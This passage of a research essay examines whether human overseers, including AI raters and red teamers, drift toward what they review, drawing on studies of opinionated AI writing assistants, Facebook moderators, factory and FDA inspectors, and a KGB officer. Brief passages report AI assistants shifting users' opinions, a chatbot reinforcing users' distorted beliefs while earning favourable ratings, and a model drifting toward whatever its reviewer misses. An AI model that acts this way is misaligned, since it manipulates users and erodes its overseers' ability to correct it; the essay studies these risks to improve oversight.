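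In the third experiment, people with the AI who noticed errors estimated its error rate fairly accurately, at about 20% compared with the true 17%, whether or not they had received a warning. But they apparently did not know that all the errors were of one type. A warning that described the type might work much better, but the employer would first have to find the bias.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

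Some reviewers also write explanations of their decisions, and others rewrite a model's bad answers, often with software that offers to finish their sentences. The software could affect how reviewers frame an issue by supplying the words they use to think about it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the team set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

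Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports that both the text and the writers' later attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

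Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, or an eighth of the scale's range. This is similar to how much AI moved opinions in the open conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ and the figure comes from a short news summary. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the slant or the change in their own views.

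Particle.news also reports that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. If so, merely reading the suggestions was enough to change their views. Warnings and disclaimers did little to reduce the effect, whereas in the chatbot experiments a warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Perhaps a warning works when people have an argument to examine, but autocomplete offers only a few words at a time.

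Both teams measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so their results are weak evidence of how long the change lasts. The results also mean that a company measuring this change in its reviewers cannot treat their written reasons as an independent record of what they think if it gives them a writing assistant.

People may also approve a text that departs from their own instructions. Yang (2026, *When History Overrides Intent*) ran an experiment with 360 people, some of whom used an AI that wrote a letter of suspension when the instruction was to cancel. In that group, 75% sent the letter, and only 11 of the senders still gave cancellation as their final intention. The others may have changed their minds when they read it, or may not have cared much about a decision the experiment had assigned to them.

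### Criteria that change during grading

People in the tissue task drifted away from a correct rule, but people who grade chatbot answers often have no settled rule to start from. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this among nine practitioners who tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. Users choose criteria and give outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with their grades.

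The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully define the criteria before seeing the outputs.

Criteria drift may well be an improvement. Someone who reads 20 summaries and notices made-up dates in several has learned to look for them. But a person could also read 20 answers with the same flattering opening and stop counting it as a fault. Shankar and colleagues did not measure which way the criteria moved or whether the later grades were better. They also could not fully separate the outputs' influence from the tool's, because a language model in EvalGen could suggest criteria. The suggestions cannot be the whole cause, though, because people who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria still went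 on refining them.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), a larger study, seems at first to show that AI outputs shift expert standards over several weeks. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, and did so again later, typically after about three weeks. The AI ideas could change between rounds, but the human-written one stayed the same, so any change in its rating had to come from the rater or from chance.

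The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The study does clearly show that people rated inconsistently. Agreement between a person's two ratings, on a measure similar to correlation, was only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Some people's ratings went up and others' went down, and neither the time between ratings nor the quality of the ideas they had just read explained the pattern.

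The study therefore gives no good evidence that the AI influenced anyone. To show an influence, it needed a group that rated the human-written idea twice without seeing AI ideas, and it had none. The small rise in that idea's ratings could have come from comparison with the AI ideas, which were rated much lower, but it could equally have come from people getting used to the form. The relative weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly.

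This inconsistency makes it hard to detect that a reviewer has changed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating of one idea has to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change is clearly more than noise. If the noise is independent between items, averaging over repeated items divides that margin by the square root of their number, so detecting a one-point shift in one person would take about 20 repeated items. Judgements of research ideas are probably noisier than most moderation decisions, but a manager will still learn almost nothing from retesting a reviewer on two or three old items.

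### What usage records can add

Unlike these experiments, companies' usage records cover real work over long periods. Anthropic's records for its coding agent show that experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Exposure may not be what causes these differences.

The records cannot establish that, because people who distrust the agent may have given up on it early. Following the same users over time would solve this problem, but the agent also improves while they use it, so someone who approves more in the sixth month may be responding correctly to a better product. The rise in interruptions is ambiguous too, because a user who reviews each step can decline a bad one, while a user who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

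Fast approvals can also come from very different habits. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In a log, a developer who did this would look the same as one who had read the code quickly and well. To separate the two, a company could give a random selection of new users automatic approval for a few months, then have everyone approve commands manually again, with some bad commands planted among them.

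Conversation records come closer to showing adoption. Sharma and colleagues examined real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found patterns in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. Mitchell and colleagues report that users rated those conversations favourably.

It is hard to say what the chatbot contributed. Someone who is starting to believe that their neighbours are spying on them may open a chat for that reason, and might otherwise have found agreement on a forum. There is no record of what they would have believed without the conversation, and a transcript contains only what they chose to type.

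Whatever their cause, the favourable ratings are a concern for human review because developers train models on people's preferences. Paid raters may be less vulnerable than these users because they mostly judge answers to other people's questions and have less to gain from being told they are right.

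## What content moderators and AI testers report about themselves

Usage records show what reviewers did but seldom what they came to believe, so someone has to ask them. The best-known answers come from Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. Newton (2019) reported in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that some of them had begun to believe the conspiracy videos they were reviewing.

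### The moderators in Phoenix

About 1,000 people moderated content at the site, which the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Over three months, Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees. Between them they described the following:

- An auditor, whose job was to check other moderators' decisions, believed that the Earth is flat and tried to win colleagues over.
- A former auditor, whom Newton calls Randy, had seen many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack and came to believe them. He also came to think that several gunmen carried out the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, although the FBI found only one.
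- Another former employee had begun to question certain aspects of the Holocaust. One moderator also heard a colleague say "the Holohoax" and took him for a Holocaust denier.
- After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators were horrified at first. As more conspiracy posts arrived, some began to doubt that the students had really been there. Chloe, a former moderator, said colleagues looked into these theories online instead of doing their jobs.

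All the interviewees had signed non-disclosure agreements, so Newton gave them pseudonyms. Some of the claims had several sources and others only one. Six moderators told him that conspiracy theories were often well received at the site. Newton also writes in his summary of findings that the site had a Holocaust denier, but the article's only evidence for this is one moderator's interpretation of an overheard remark.

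Facebook then invited Newton to visit. Five employees volunteered to talk to him. With their boss sitting beside them, they said they felt safe and supported. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Neither the company nor Newton provided any record of what the moderators had believed before they took the job.

Newton also gives no example of anyone leaving a post up because they believed it. Such a case might not have shown up in the site's own accuracy figures. An auditor checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and Facebook's staff rechecked only some of those. If a moderator and an auditor shared a false belief, a wrong decision they agreed on would usually have counted as correct.

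### Whether the job changed their beliefs

Two days after the article appeared, Scott Alexander's blog post *In Mod We Trust* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) suggested a simpler explanation. Every large workplace may have one or two conspiracy enthusiasts, and the reporter may have sought them out because they made a better story.

Whether that is enough depends on how common such beliefs are among people who have never moderated anything. If 1% of adults held one of them, a site with 1,000 moderators would employ about ten believers before anyone had watched a video. Newton's interviews are slightly harder to explain this way, because two of his dozen interviewees held such beliefs themselves. In a random sample of 12, the chance of finding at least two believers is about 0.6% if 1% of the public believes, but 34% if 10% does. The right percentage also depends on what people are asked, since doubting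 part of the official account of 9/11 is much less extreme than thinking the Earth is flat.

The dozen were not a random sample, either. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* that the people in journalists' accounts may show symptoms more often than moderators in general. They could easily hold strange beliefs more often, too. A proper comparison would ask the same questions of moderators and, say, call-centre workers in the same city, including those with no complaints about their job.

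Still, a fixed share of conspiracy enthusiasts cannot explain the changes in belief reported in the article. Randy said he changed his mind after seeing the videos, and Chloe's colleagues were horrified by the Parkland shooting before they doubted it. But these accounts rely on memory, and someone who now accepts a theory may misremember how firmly they once rejected it.

Alexander also asked why these theories have not spread to far more people if mere contact with them is enough to persuade people, and why the moderators did not come to believe the debunkings instead. He suggested that users may never report debunkings for review. A queue of reported posts would then contain a claim many times and hardly ever a rebuttal. That would be a more lopsided selection than the one the paid Fox News viewers saw on CNN.

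The first question is harder to answer if exposure is the only cause, especially since repetition had just a slight effect on the moderators at TaskUs. In Phoenix, the flat-Earth auditor and the people spreading doubts about Parkland were the moderators' colleagues, whereas Alexander assumed that the moderators were ordinary people with no social connection to whoever was spreading the theories.

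The working conditions gave colleagues unusual influence over each other. Moderators could not discuss the job with friends or family, and one moderator, Sara, said this made people grow close very quickly. Some competed to send each other the most racist or offensive memes. Li, a former moderator who joined in the jokes, accidentally said offensive things at the grocery store. He knew the remarks were offensive, so his standards for what to say had slipped without any change in what he believed. He blamed the joking with colleagues, and a lighter moderation queue would not have stopped that.

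If beliefs spread between colleagues, counting believers can be misleading. Ten believers on one floor might each have been persuaded by the videos, or one auditor might have persuaded the other nine. A study would therefore have to compare many teams or sites, since a thousand moderators in one building could provide little more evidence than a single case.

Some people may also have seen the article as an opportunity to convert moderators. A commenter under Alexander's post reported finding a discussion on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about whether its users could do this by posting enough on Facebook. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible enough that a company should expect someone to try it.

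### How one story became several citations

The claim that moderators take on fringe views now appears in several academic papers, but most of the citations lead back to journalism. Steiger and colleagues, who reviewed existing research and did not interview moderators, cite Newton's reporting as their source on altered belief systems. Pendse and colleagues cite Newton and a law review article. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) cites Newton and two other magazine or news pieces.

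These three papers are mainly about wellbeing and mention beliefs only in passing. They rely on the same reporting, and none includes a measurement of whether moderators believed the claims in their queues, so together they give little more support than the reporting alone.

### Distrust, numbness and distress

Researchers have looked more closely at moderators' mental health, but the evidence is still thin. According to The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, there are no baseline rates among moderators for conditions such as secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop from contact with other people's trauma.

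*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) draws heavily on interviews that Ruth Spence and colleagues held with moderators. Some who had reviewed child sexual abuse material had intrusive thoughts about it, avoided children or became overly watchful around them. They also reported anger, poor sleep and more distrust of other people. Moderators have described a darker, more cynical view of the world, which may last after they leave the job. The change can be so gradual that they do not notice it in themselves.

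A darker view of people is a real change of belief, but it is different from adopting the attitudes in the monitored material. A moderator who no longer trusts strangers after watching hundreds of abuse videos has generalised from a very unrepresentative sample of human behaviour, but has not come to approve of abuse. One moderator whom Pendse and colleagues mention coped by thinking about the good and inventive things that most users post, which is a sensible way to correct for that sample.

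Distrust could still affect decisions. A moderator who expects the worst of people may read an ambiguous message to a child as grooming, and so remove more content. Numbness would have the opposite effect. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud a person's judgement. Another felt less empathy and compassion, and a third felt both hardened and hypersensitive. If a team has both distrustful and numb moderators, its overall removal rate might hardly change even as its members' decisions differ more.

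Numbness also partly protects moderators. Pendse and colleagues write that it seems to develop naturally as moderators adapt, and one training approach is meant to balance emotional distance at work with normal reactions outside it. That distance may be good for the moderator, but in the research on repeated wrongdoing, people who felt less anger also condemned the acts slightly less. A company that teaches emotional distance should therefore check whether its moderators' standards shift.

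Pendse and colleagues write that in a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues, "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress. The word "only" suggests an error, so the figure needs checking against the original before anyone relies on it. In the same survey, moderators who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. That fits the idea that the content does harm, although moderators who see more of it may also have worse shifts or stricter targets.

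Another survey by the same team found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while using mental health services made no significant difference. These conversations seem to help moderators cope, but they are apparently also how conspiracy theories spread in Phoenix. Keeping moderators apart would probably be a mistake, but a company might have someone well informed join the conversations.

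As far as these accounts show, none of this research measured whether moderators had adopted the views they moderated. Gonzalez and Matias identified 1,673 potential papers on psychological measures in related occupations, reviewed 143 and picked out 12 mental health measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers. Burnout questionnaires, for example, measure exhaustion and similar problems, so a moderator could score well on them while believing that the government staged 9/11.

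Gonzalez and Matias mention a hypothesis that moderators' worldviews may come to align with what they see when hate speech accompanies violent or graphic content. They call for larger studies that follow people over time. Those studies would need to cover moderators' beliefs about specific claims as well as their sleep and mood.

### People who test AI systems

Researchers know less about red teamers, who try to make AI models misbehave. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 and interviewed 22 people who moderated, labelled or tested content. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming, and most of these also did other content work, so it is difficult to tell which of their problems came from testing AI.

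Participants' sleep quality averaged between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break from it (0.43). These correlations correspond to about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep quality, and poor sleepers may differ from good sleepers in other ways. Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and technology companies, so people who had quit in distress were probably underrepresented.

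Most participants worked with the content for 30 to 40 hours a week, compared with a median of 15 for red teamers. But the red teamers' hours were more demanding. One tester described reading white supremacist blogs, absorbing how people there used language and bringing it back to the team. Some felt worse about themselves as they became better at getting a model to produce harmful output.

Zhang and colleagues call this moral injury, the distress people feel when they act against their own moral code. It is a serious harm, but it is almost the opposite of adopting the views in the material. A tester who feels guilty about writing racist propaganda still thinks racism is wrong, and would have less reason to feel guilty if they had come to agree with the propaganda. An employer who watches only for distress could therefore overlook a tester whose views had changed. But the absence of guilt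 doesn't prove that a tester's views have changed, because many people can treat the task as a game or a technical puzzle.

One tester preferred a prepared list of prompts because it let them think "I didn't come up with this". If red teamers are prone to self-persuasion, a prepared list might also protect their beliefs. Nobody has tested this, and using a list would probably make the testing less inventive.

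Pendse and colleagues base their case on other professions and present no new data on red teamers. They describe actors who played patients for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life, and others who confused a character's thoughts with their own. A tester who spends weeks imitating extremists might have a similar experience. However, testers only need words that get past a model's safeguards, and don't have to feel what a character feels, as actors usually try to do. The effects on the actors also differ considerably from adopting a new political conviction.

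People may feel distress even when they know the other party is a machine. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text, as many testers do with a model. This helps explain why testing can be upsetting, but it doesn't show that people come to agree with what they act out.

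Some accounts are positive. Pendse and colleagues note that red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Organisers of a large public red-teaming event called it safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, object that people may need help without seeking it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, all nine red teamers had access to professional support, but only five had used it.

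Zhang and colleagues list moral injury, poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance as the lasting effects on content workers, but not changes in political or moral views. Blake Lemoine at Google, the best-known tester to change his mind, changed it about the model itself. However, we can't conclude that changes in political or moral views are rare, because so few red teamers have been studied and the studies didn't ask them directly about their beliefs.

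### How stress could change beliefs

Harm to overseers' wellbeing could lead to a change in their views. A week after the Phoenix article, The Verge quoted Mike Wood, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories. He said that people are more likely to believe such theories after stressful events, such as a divorce or a death in the family, and find them more plausible when they feel they have lost control. He added that existing research had not assessed the effect of repeated exposure to the theories.

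The Phoenix moderators had a lot of stress and little control over their work. Managers tracked their time to the second, the guidance on what to remove changed almost daily, and a few errors a week could get someone fired. Stress might also make moderators easier to persuade by exhausting them, since someone who has slept badly may not have the energy to look for the flaw in a convincing video.

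Randy's case shows how hard it is to work out what caused what. He had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, slept with a gun at his side and searched his house for intruders each morning. The stress may have made the 9/11 videos more convincing. Believing them may also have increased his stress, because someone who thinks the authorities are hiding the truth about mass killings has more to fear. Or the violent videos may have caused the disorder while the conspiracy videos separately changed his beliefs.

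Comparing teams with different queues would help separate these explanations. If stress alone makes people credulous, moderators of violent videos should come to believe conspiracy theories as often as equally stressed moderators of misinformation. If exposure matters, the misinformation team should come to believe more of them, mainly those in its own queue. If colleagues spread the theories, believers should cluster among people who work and take breaks together, whatever they review. The Phoenix moderators saw racist jokes, murders and conspiracy theories in one mixed queue and spent their breaks together, so we cannot tell from their stories which explanation is right.

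Counselling might relieve a moderator's stress without correcting a false belief they had picked up. Facebook was planning to survey its moderators about their "resiliency" at the time, and Newton suggested adding a question or two about conspiracy theories. That would have been an easy way to get a first estimate of how many moderators believed them.

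## Inspection records of auditors who return to the same site

Employers of factory auditors and government inspectors record who visited which site, when, and what faults they reported, whereas the Phoenix moderators left no record of how their judgements changed. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of real decisions by people who had been to a site before with decisions by people who had not. A missed fault can also be deadly. In 2012, auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

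Inspection records can show whether auditors report fewer problems after repeated visits to the same site. A decline could result from lost attention, a shift in standards or identification with the people who run the site. The records cannot show whether overseers adopt the arguments they monitor, because inspectors look for blocked exits and faulty procedures rather than reading arguments.

### Fewer violations on a return visit

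*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Auditors marked each item on a common list as a violation or not, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. In 15% of audits, someone on the team had audited the same factory before. Those teams reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

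Factories may improve between audits, so Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already undergone. Reported violations fell over time, regardless of who visited. Auditors reported 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. The 4% is in addition to that decline. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably didn't send returning auditors to better factories. But the assignment was not random, and Short and colleagues call for field experiments that assign auditors randomly.

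Other features of the audit mattered at least as much:

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |
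| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |

Experience in the job increased the number of violations reported, whereas familiarity with the site reduced it. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. A study of AI reviewers that measured only their total time in the job could therefore fail to separate gains in skill from losses caused by seeing the same model too often.

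Restaurant inspections in Florida show a larger effect of familiarity. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, compared an inspector's second visit with the visit of the new inspector who followed. After adjusting for each inspector's general strictness, they found that new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations.

### Four explanations

Short and colleagues could not identify why returning auditors reported less. At least four explanations are plausible, and they predict different things:

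| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The site really improved | Fewer problems later, and little for a new inspector to add |
| Complacency | The inspector overlooks violations of many kinds, and reminders help |
| A relationship with the managers | The inspector sees violations but excuses them, so reminders help little |
| Commitment to earlier judgements | The inspector mainly misses what they passed last time |

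The Florida results are hard to explain by improvement alone, since the restaurants would have had to get worse just as a new inspector arrived. Jin and Lee think inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Their 2013 paper, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, supports the idea that attention limits what inspectors find. When Florida gave inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations, they detected 11% more violations. A reminder should do little for someone who has noticed a violation and is letting it go as a favour. However, the device reminded inspectors on every visit, so its overall effect doesn't show that attention falls as they get to know a restaurant.

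### Whether inspections still predict recalls

A count of reported violations is a poor measure of an inspector's judgement, because a lower count can mean a better site or a worse inspection. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoids this problem by checking whether plants had to recall products after they were inspected. It covers seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Ball points out in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are hard to manipulate.

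An investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted recalls well, but later inspections by the same person predicted them less well. Compared with the first visit, the risk of a recall was also 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, regardless of the inspection's outcome. We would expect the risk to fall if the plants had improved between visits.

Ball and colleagues found no sign that the higher risk arose because the FDA sent the same investigators back to troubled plants. In their online appendix, neither a plant's recent recalls nor the result of its previous inspection predicted how familiar its investigator was with it. The higher risk also remained when they compared each investigator's visits only with that person's other visits. But the study was not an experiment either, and plants can differ in ways that do not appear in FDA records.

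The appendix also has a result that makes leniency look less likely. Investigators who knew a plant well were about as likely as newcomers to conclude that it needed official action, the most serious of three possible outcomes. If familiarity had only raised their threshold, they should have reached that conclusion less often. Their serious findings were about as frequent but predicted recalls less well, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity. The estimate is imprecise, though, and if the plants were getting worse, an unchanged rate could be a sign of leniency.

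In *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2017), Ball says the findings suggest that inspectors risk becoming complacent. Siemsen adds that managers who know the investigator may relax the plant's own standards, in which case familiarity would change the plant as well as the inspector.

Whether a colleague inspects the plant between an investigator's visits seems to matter a great deal. Of the 1,570 repeat visits, 1,147 were by the person who had also done the plant's previous inspection. Each additional consecutive visit by the same person was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. When investigators returned after a colleague's inspection, the risk was about 40% lower. Both groups had met the managers before and had earlier judgements to defend, so neither relationships nor commitment can easily explain the whole pattern.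 The colleague's report may have given the returning investigator new things to look for, or the plant may have stayed more careful because it did not know whom to expect. However, only 423 visits followed a colleague's inspection, and plants that see several investigators may be unusual.

### Financial auditors, who may get better with time

Financial auditors are the main counterexample. They often return to the same client for years, and regulators worry that they grow too close to it. The United States makes an audit's lead partner step down after five years, while the European Union also makes large companies change their audit firm, normally after ten. Opponents of these rules argue that a new auditor doesn't yet understand the business and may miss serious errors.

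The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* describes a study by Bell, Causholli and Knechel of 265 audits that an international firm had graded internally. First-year audits were more likely to get a low grade. For companies regulated by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, audit quality rose slowly and was not significantly above the first-year level until the firm had audited them for more than 13 years. For private companies, quality rose quickly after the first year but fell back to about the first-year level when the firm had audited them for a very long time.

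Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how long errors lasted in a company's accounts. They studied 3,465 misstatements over 14 years, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). They counted the auditor's years with the client only up to the start of the misstatement, so that a long-lasting error would not inflate the length of the relationship. Within the first ten years, each extra year with the client made a misstatement last about 2% longer. After ten years, additional time made no significant difference.

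Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were in order. Misstatements at these companies came to light sooner than at similar companies that kept the same auditor. Of these studies, this comes closest to testing commitment, because the new auditors had never approved the faulty accounts. But they would also have found errors faster because they were seeing the accounts for the first time and, after the scandal that destroyed Andersen, had good reason to distrust its work.

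Both findings could partly reflect which auditor-client relationships last. A company with bad accounts may fall out with its auditor early, which would make short relationships look worse than they are. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found that clients who went on to stay with an auditor for a long time differed from other clients at the start. When they followed the same client and auditor over the years, they found no evidence that audit quality changed in either direction. This is a bigger problem for the claim that familiarity improves audits than for Singer and Zhang's finding, because their Andersen test does not depend on who chose to stay.

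Changing the partner in charge also seems to make little difference on average. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) studied 3,333 US clients and 3,852 changes of partner, and found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term. The tests were precise enough to detect fairly small changes in one common measure of accounting quality. New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year, which may have made up for their unfamiliarity with the client. Clients announced corrections to their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which was the only sign that new partners brought a fresh look.

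A new partner at the same firm may hesitate to criticise a colleague's work, whereas a new firm has less reason to hold back. Florio (2024) reports this argument in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, and it would fit the contrast between the Andersen clients and the routine changes of partner. But the two studies used different measures and covered different years. Across the 128 studies Florio reviewed, results for and against compulsory rotation were about even until 2015 and have leaned slightly in favour since.

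Familiarity might do less harm in financial auditing because US regulators inspect auditors' work, a second partner reviews it, and investors can sue. *Audit regulation and auditors’ behaviour* (2025) reports some evidence that audits improved after the United States made auditors disclose how long they had served a client. The improvement was not clearly larger among auditors who had served a client for a long time, so public scrutiny may make auditors more careful in general rather than undoing an effect of familiarity.

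### How an AI model resembles a familiar factory

Someone who reviews one AI model for months learns where it tends to fail, much as an auditor learns a factory. That knowledge helps as long as the model keeps failing in the same places. A rater who has often caught a model inventing references will check every reference, but may skim the arithmetic because it has always been right. Short and colleagues suspected that returning auditors would likewise concentrate on the areas they had highlighted before.

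However, a model can change much faster than a factory. A developer can replace the model overnight and keep its name, so the reviewer's knowledge may be out of date without anyone having told them. This weakens the argument for familiarity drawn from financial auditing, where an auditor's knowledge of a client's business stays useful for years.

Inspectors also have much less contact with a plant than reviewers have with a model. Only 285 of the FDA's 4,767 inspections were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant, and a reviewer can see more than 285 of a model's outputs in a few days. We can't extrapolate from the rise in recall risk at the third visit to a reviewer's three-thousandth output. Inspectors also have time to forget between visits, while a reviewer returns to the same model every day.

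A reviewer may well know the people who built a model, and the developer often pays for the review, though the model itself has no managers to befriend and cannot offer a bribe. In the factory audits, reported violations dropped more when the supplier paid than when the auditor was familiar. A chatbot can also be friendly to its reviewer, unlike the physical hazards a factory auditor inspects.

Siemsen suggested that staff at a plant relax when they know their investigator. The most worrying difference with AI is that a model trained on one reviewer's approvals could shift towards whatever that reviewer fails to catch, without anyone intending it.

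AI review has one large advantage for research. A company can save a model's outputs and show the same ones to a veteran and a newcomer, whereas nobody can preserve a factory as it was at an earlier inspection. If neither reviewer finds much wrong, the model has probably improved. If the newcomer catches many kinds of fault that the veteran overlooked, complacency is more likely. If the veteran mostly misses faults in the kinds of output they approved in their first weeks, commitment to earlier judgements would be the better explanation. To test whether the veteran's relationship with the model affects their judgement, the company could hide which model wrote each output and see whether the veteran becomes stricter.

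## Cases of officers and testers who sided with what they were watching

Some police and intelligence officers have warned, protected or married the people they were watching. This goes beyond leniency, since a factory auditor can become lenient without taking the factory's side. We can learn more about motives from these cases than from inspection records, because courts, journalists and the officers themselves have described what happened.

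Overseers may adopt claims they have read, come to identify with someone they know, or change sides for money or a better career. An officer who takes a bribe may have the same beliefs as before, since the job only put them in contact with someone willing to pay.

### A KGB captain who read forbidden books

Viktor Orekhov is the best-known officer who may have changed because of what he read. He worked from 1971 to 1978 in the branch of the KGB, the Soviet security service, that dealt with dissidents, and he began to warn them of searches and arrests. According to JTA's *Former KGB officer who aided dissidents immigrates to U.S*, he tried to help the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the Jewish activist Anatoly Sharansky, among others. A former political prisoner quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Turncoat Tries To Evade Grip Of Old KGB* said that Orekhov had saved many people he knew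 from prison. Amnesty International's *Viktor Orekhov* (1996) gives his sentence as eight years in a labour colony.

Discovery's *KGB Dissident*, a documentary built on Orekhov's testimony, links his change of heart to the banned literature he could read as a KGB officer. According to the film, a number of the books made him question his role, but it names none of them. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Trial [1] of Morozov, June 1979 (53.14)* (1979), from the dissidents' underground journal, reports that in early 1977 a dissident named Mark Morozov gave Orekhov two parts of *The Inertia of Fear*, Valentin Turchin's book on socialism and totalitarianism. Morozov said that Orekhov's superiors knew about the forbidden literature and did not object, because his job gave him the right to read it.

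Turchin's book probably did not start Orekhov's change of sides. The publisher's description of *Viktor Orekhov* (Jallot, 2022) dates the change to two years before his arrest in August 1978, or about mid-1976. If that is right, he was already helping dissidents when Morozov gave him the book. He could have read other books earlier, since the court that tried Morozov listed only the episodes in the charges against Morozov. Morozov is also an imperfect witness. He testified after investigators promised him a suspended sentence, and he later regretted cooperating.

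Orekhov had another reason to change his mind, apart from books. The catalogue entry for King's Collections' *Transcript of interview with KGB officer and dissident Victor Orekhov, 1997* lists his disillusionment with the treatment of dissidents after the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised, among other things, to respect human rights. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to check whether the government kept its promise, and the KGB pursued its members. The interview also covers surveillance methods and the use of psychiatry as a punishment, so Orekhov knew in some detail what his colleagues were doing.

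Orekhov's reading and his work probably reinforced each other. A book arguing that the state persecutes harmless people is more convincing to someone who helps persecute them and can check the book against what he sees at work. The Phoenix moderators who came to believe conspiracy videos had no such way to check the claims. Orekhov seems to have learned something true rather than been manipulated.

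Personal contact also mattered, at least to how Orekhov helped. Morozov passed on warnings of searches in May 1978 and of the arrest of the dissident Alexander Podrabinek, and supplied passes to another dissident's trial. The available accounts don't show whether Orekhov began to sympathise with the dissidents before or after he got to know Morozov. Money is easier to rule out as a motive. Orekhov served seven years according to The Christian Science Monitor and eight according to The Moscow Times' *Dissident Orekhov's Term Reduced*, and emigrated in 1997 after Russian courts refused to clear his name. The publisher of Jallot's book describes him as delivering pizzas in the United States.

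From the KGB's point of view, Orekhov was a failure of oversight. Sergei Kovalyov, a leading Russian human rights activist, argued that nobody should be tried for a crime that prevents a bigger one. An employer whose reviewer changes sides should therefore at least consider whether the reviewer is right.

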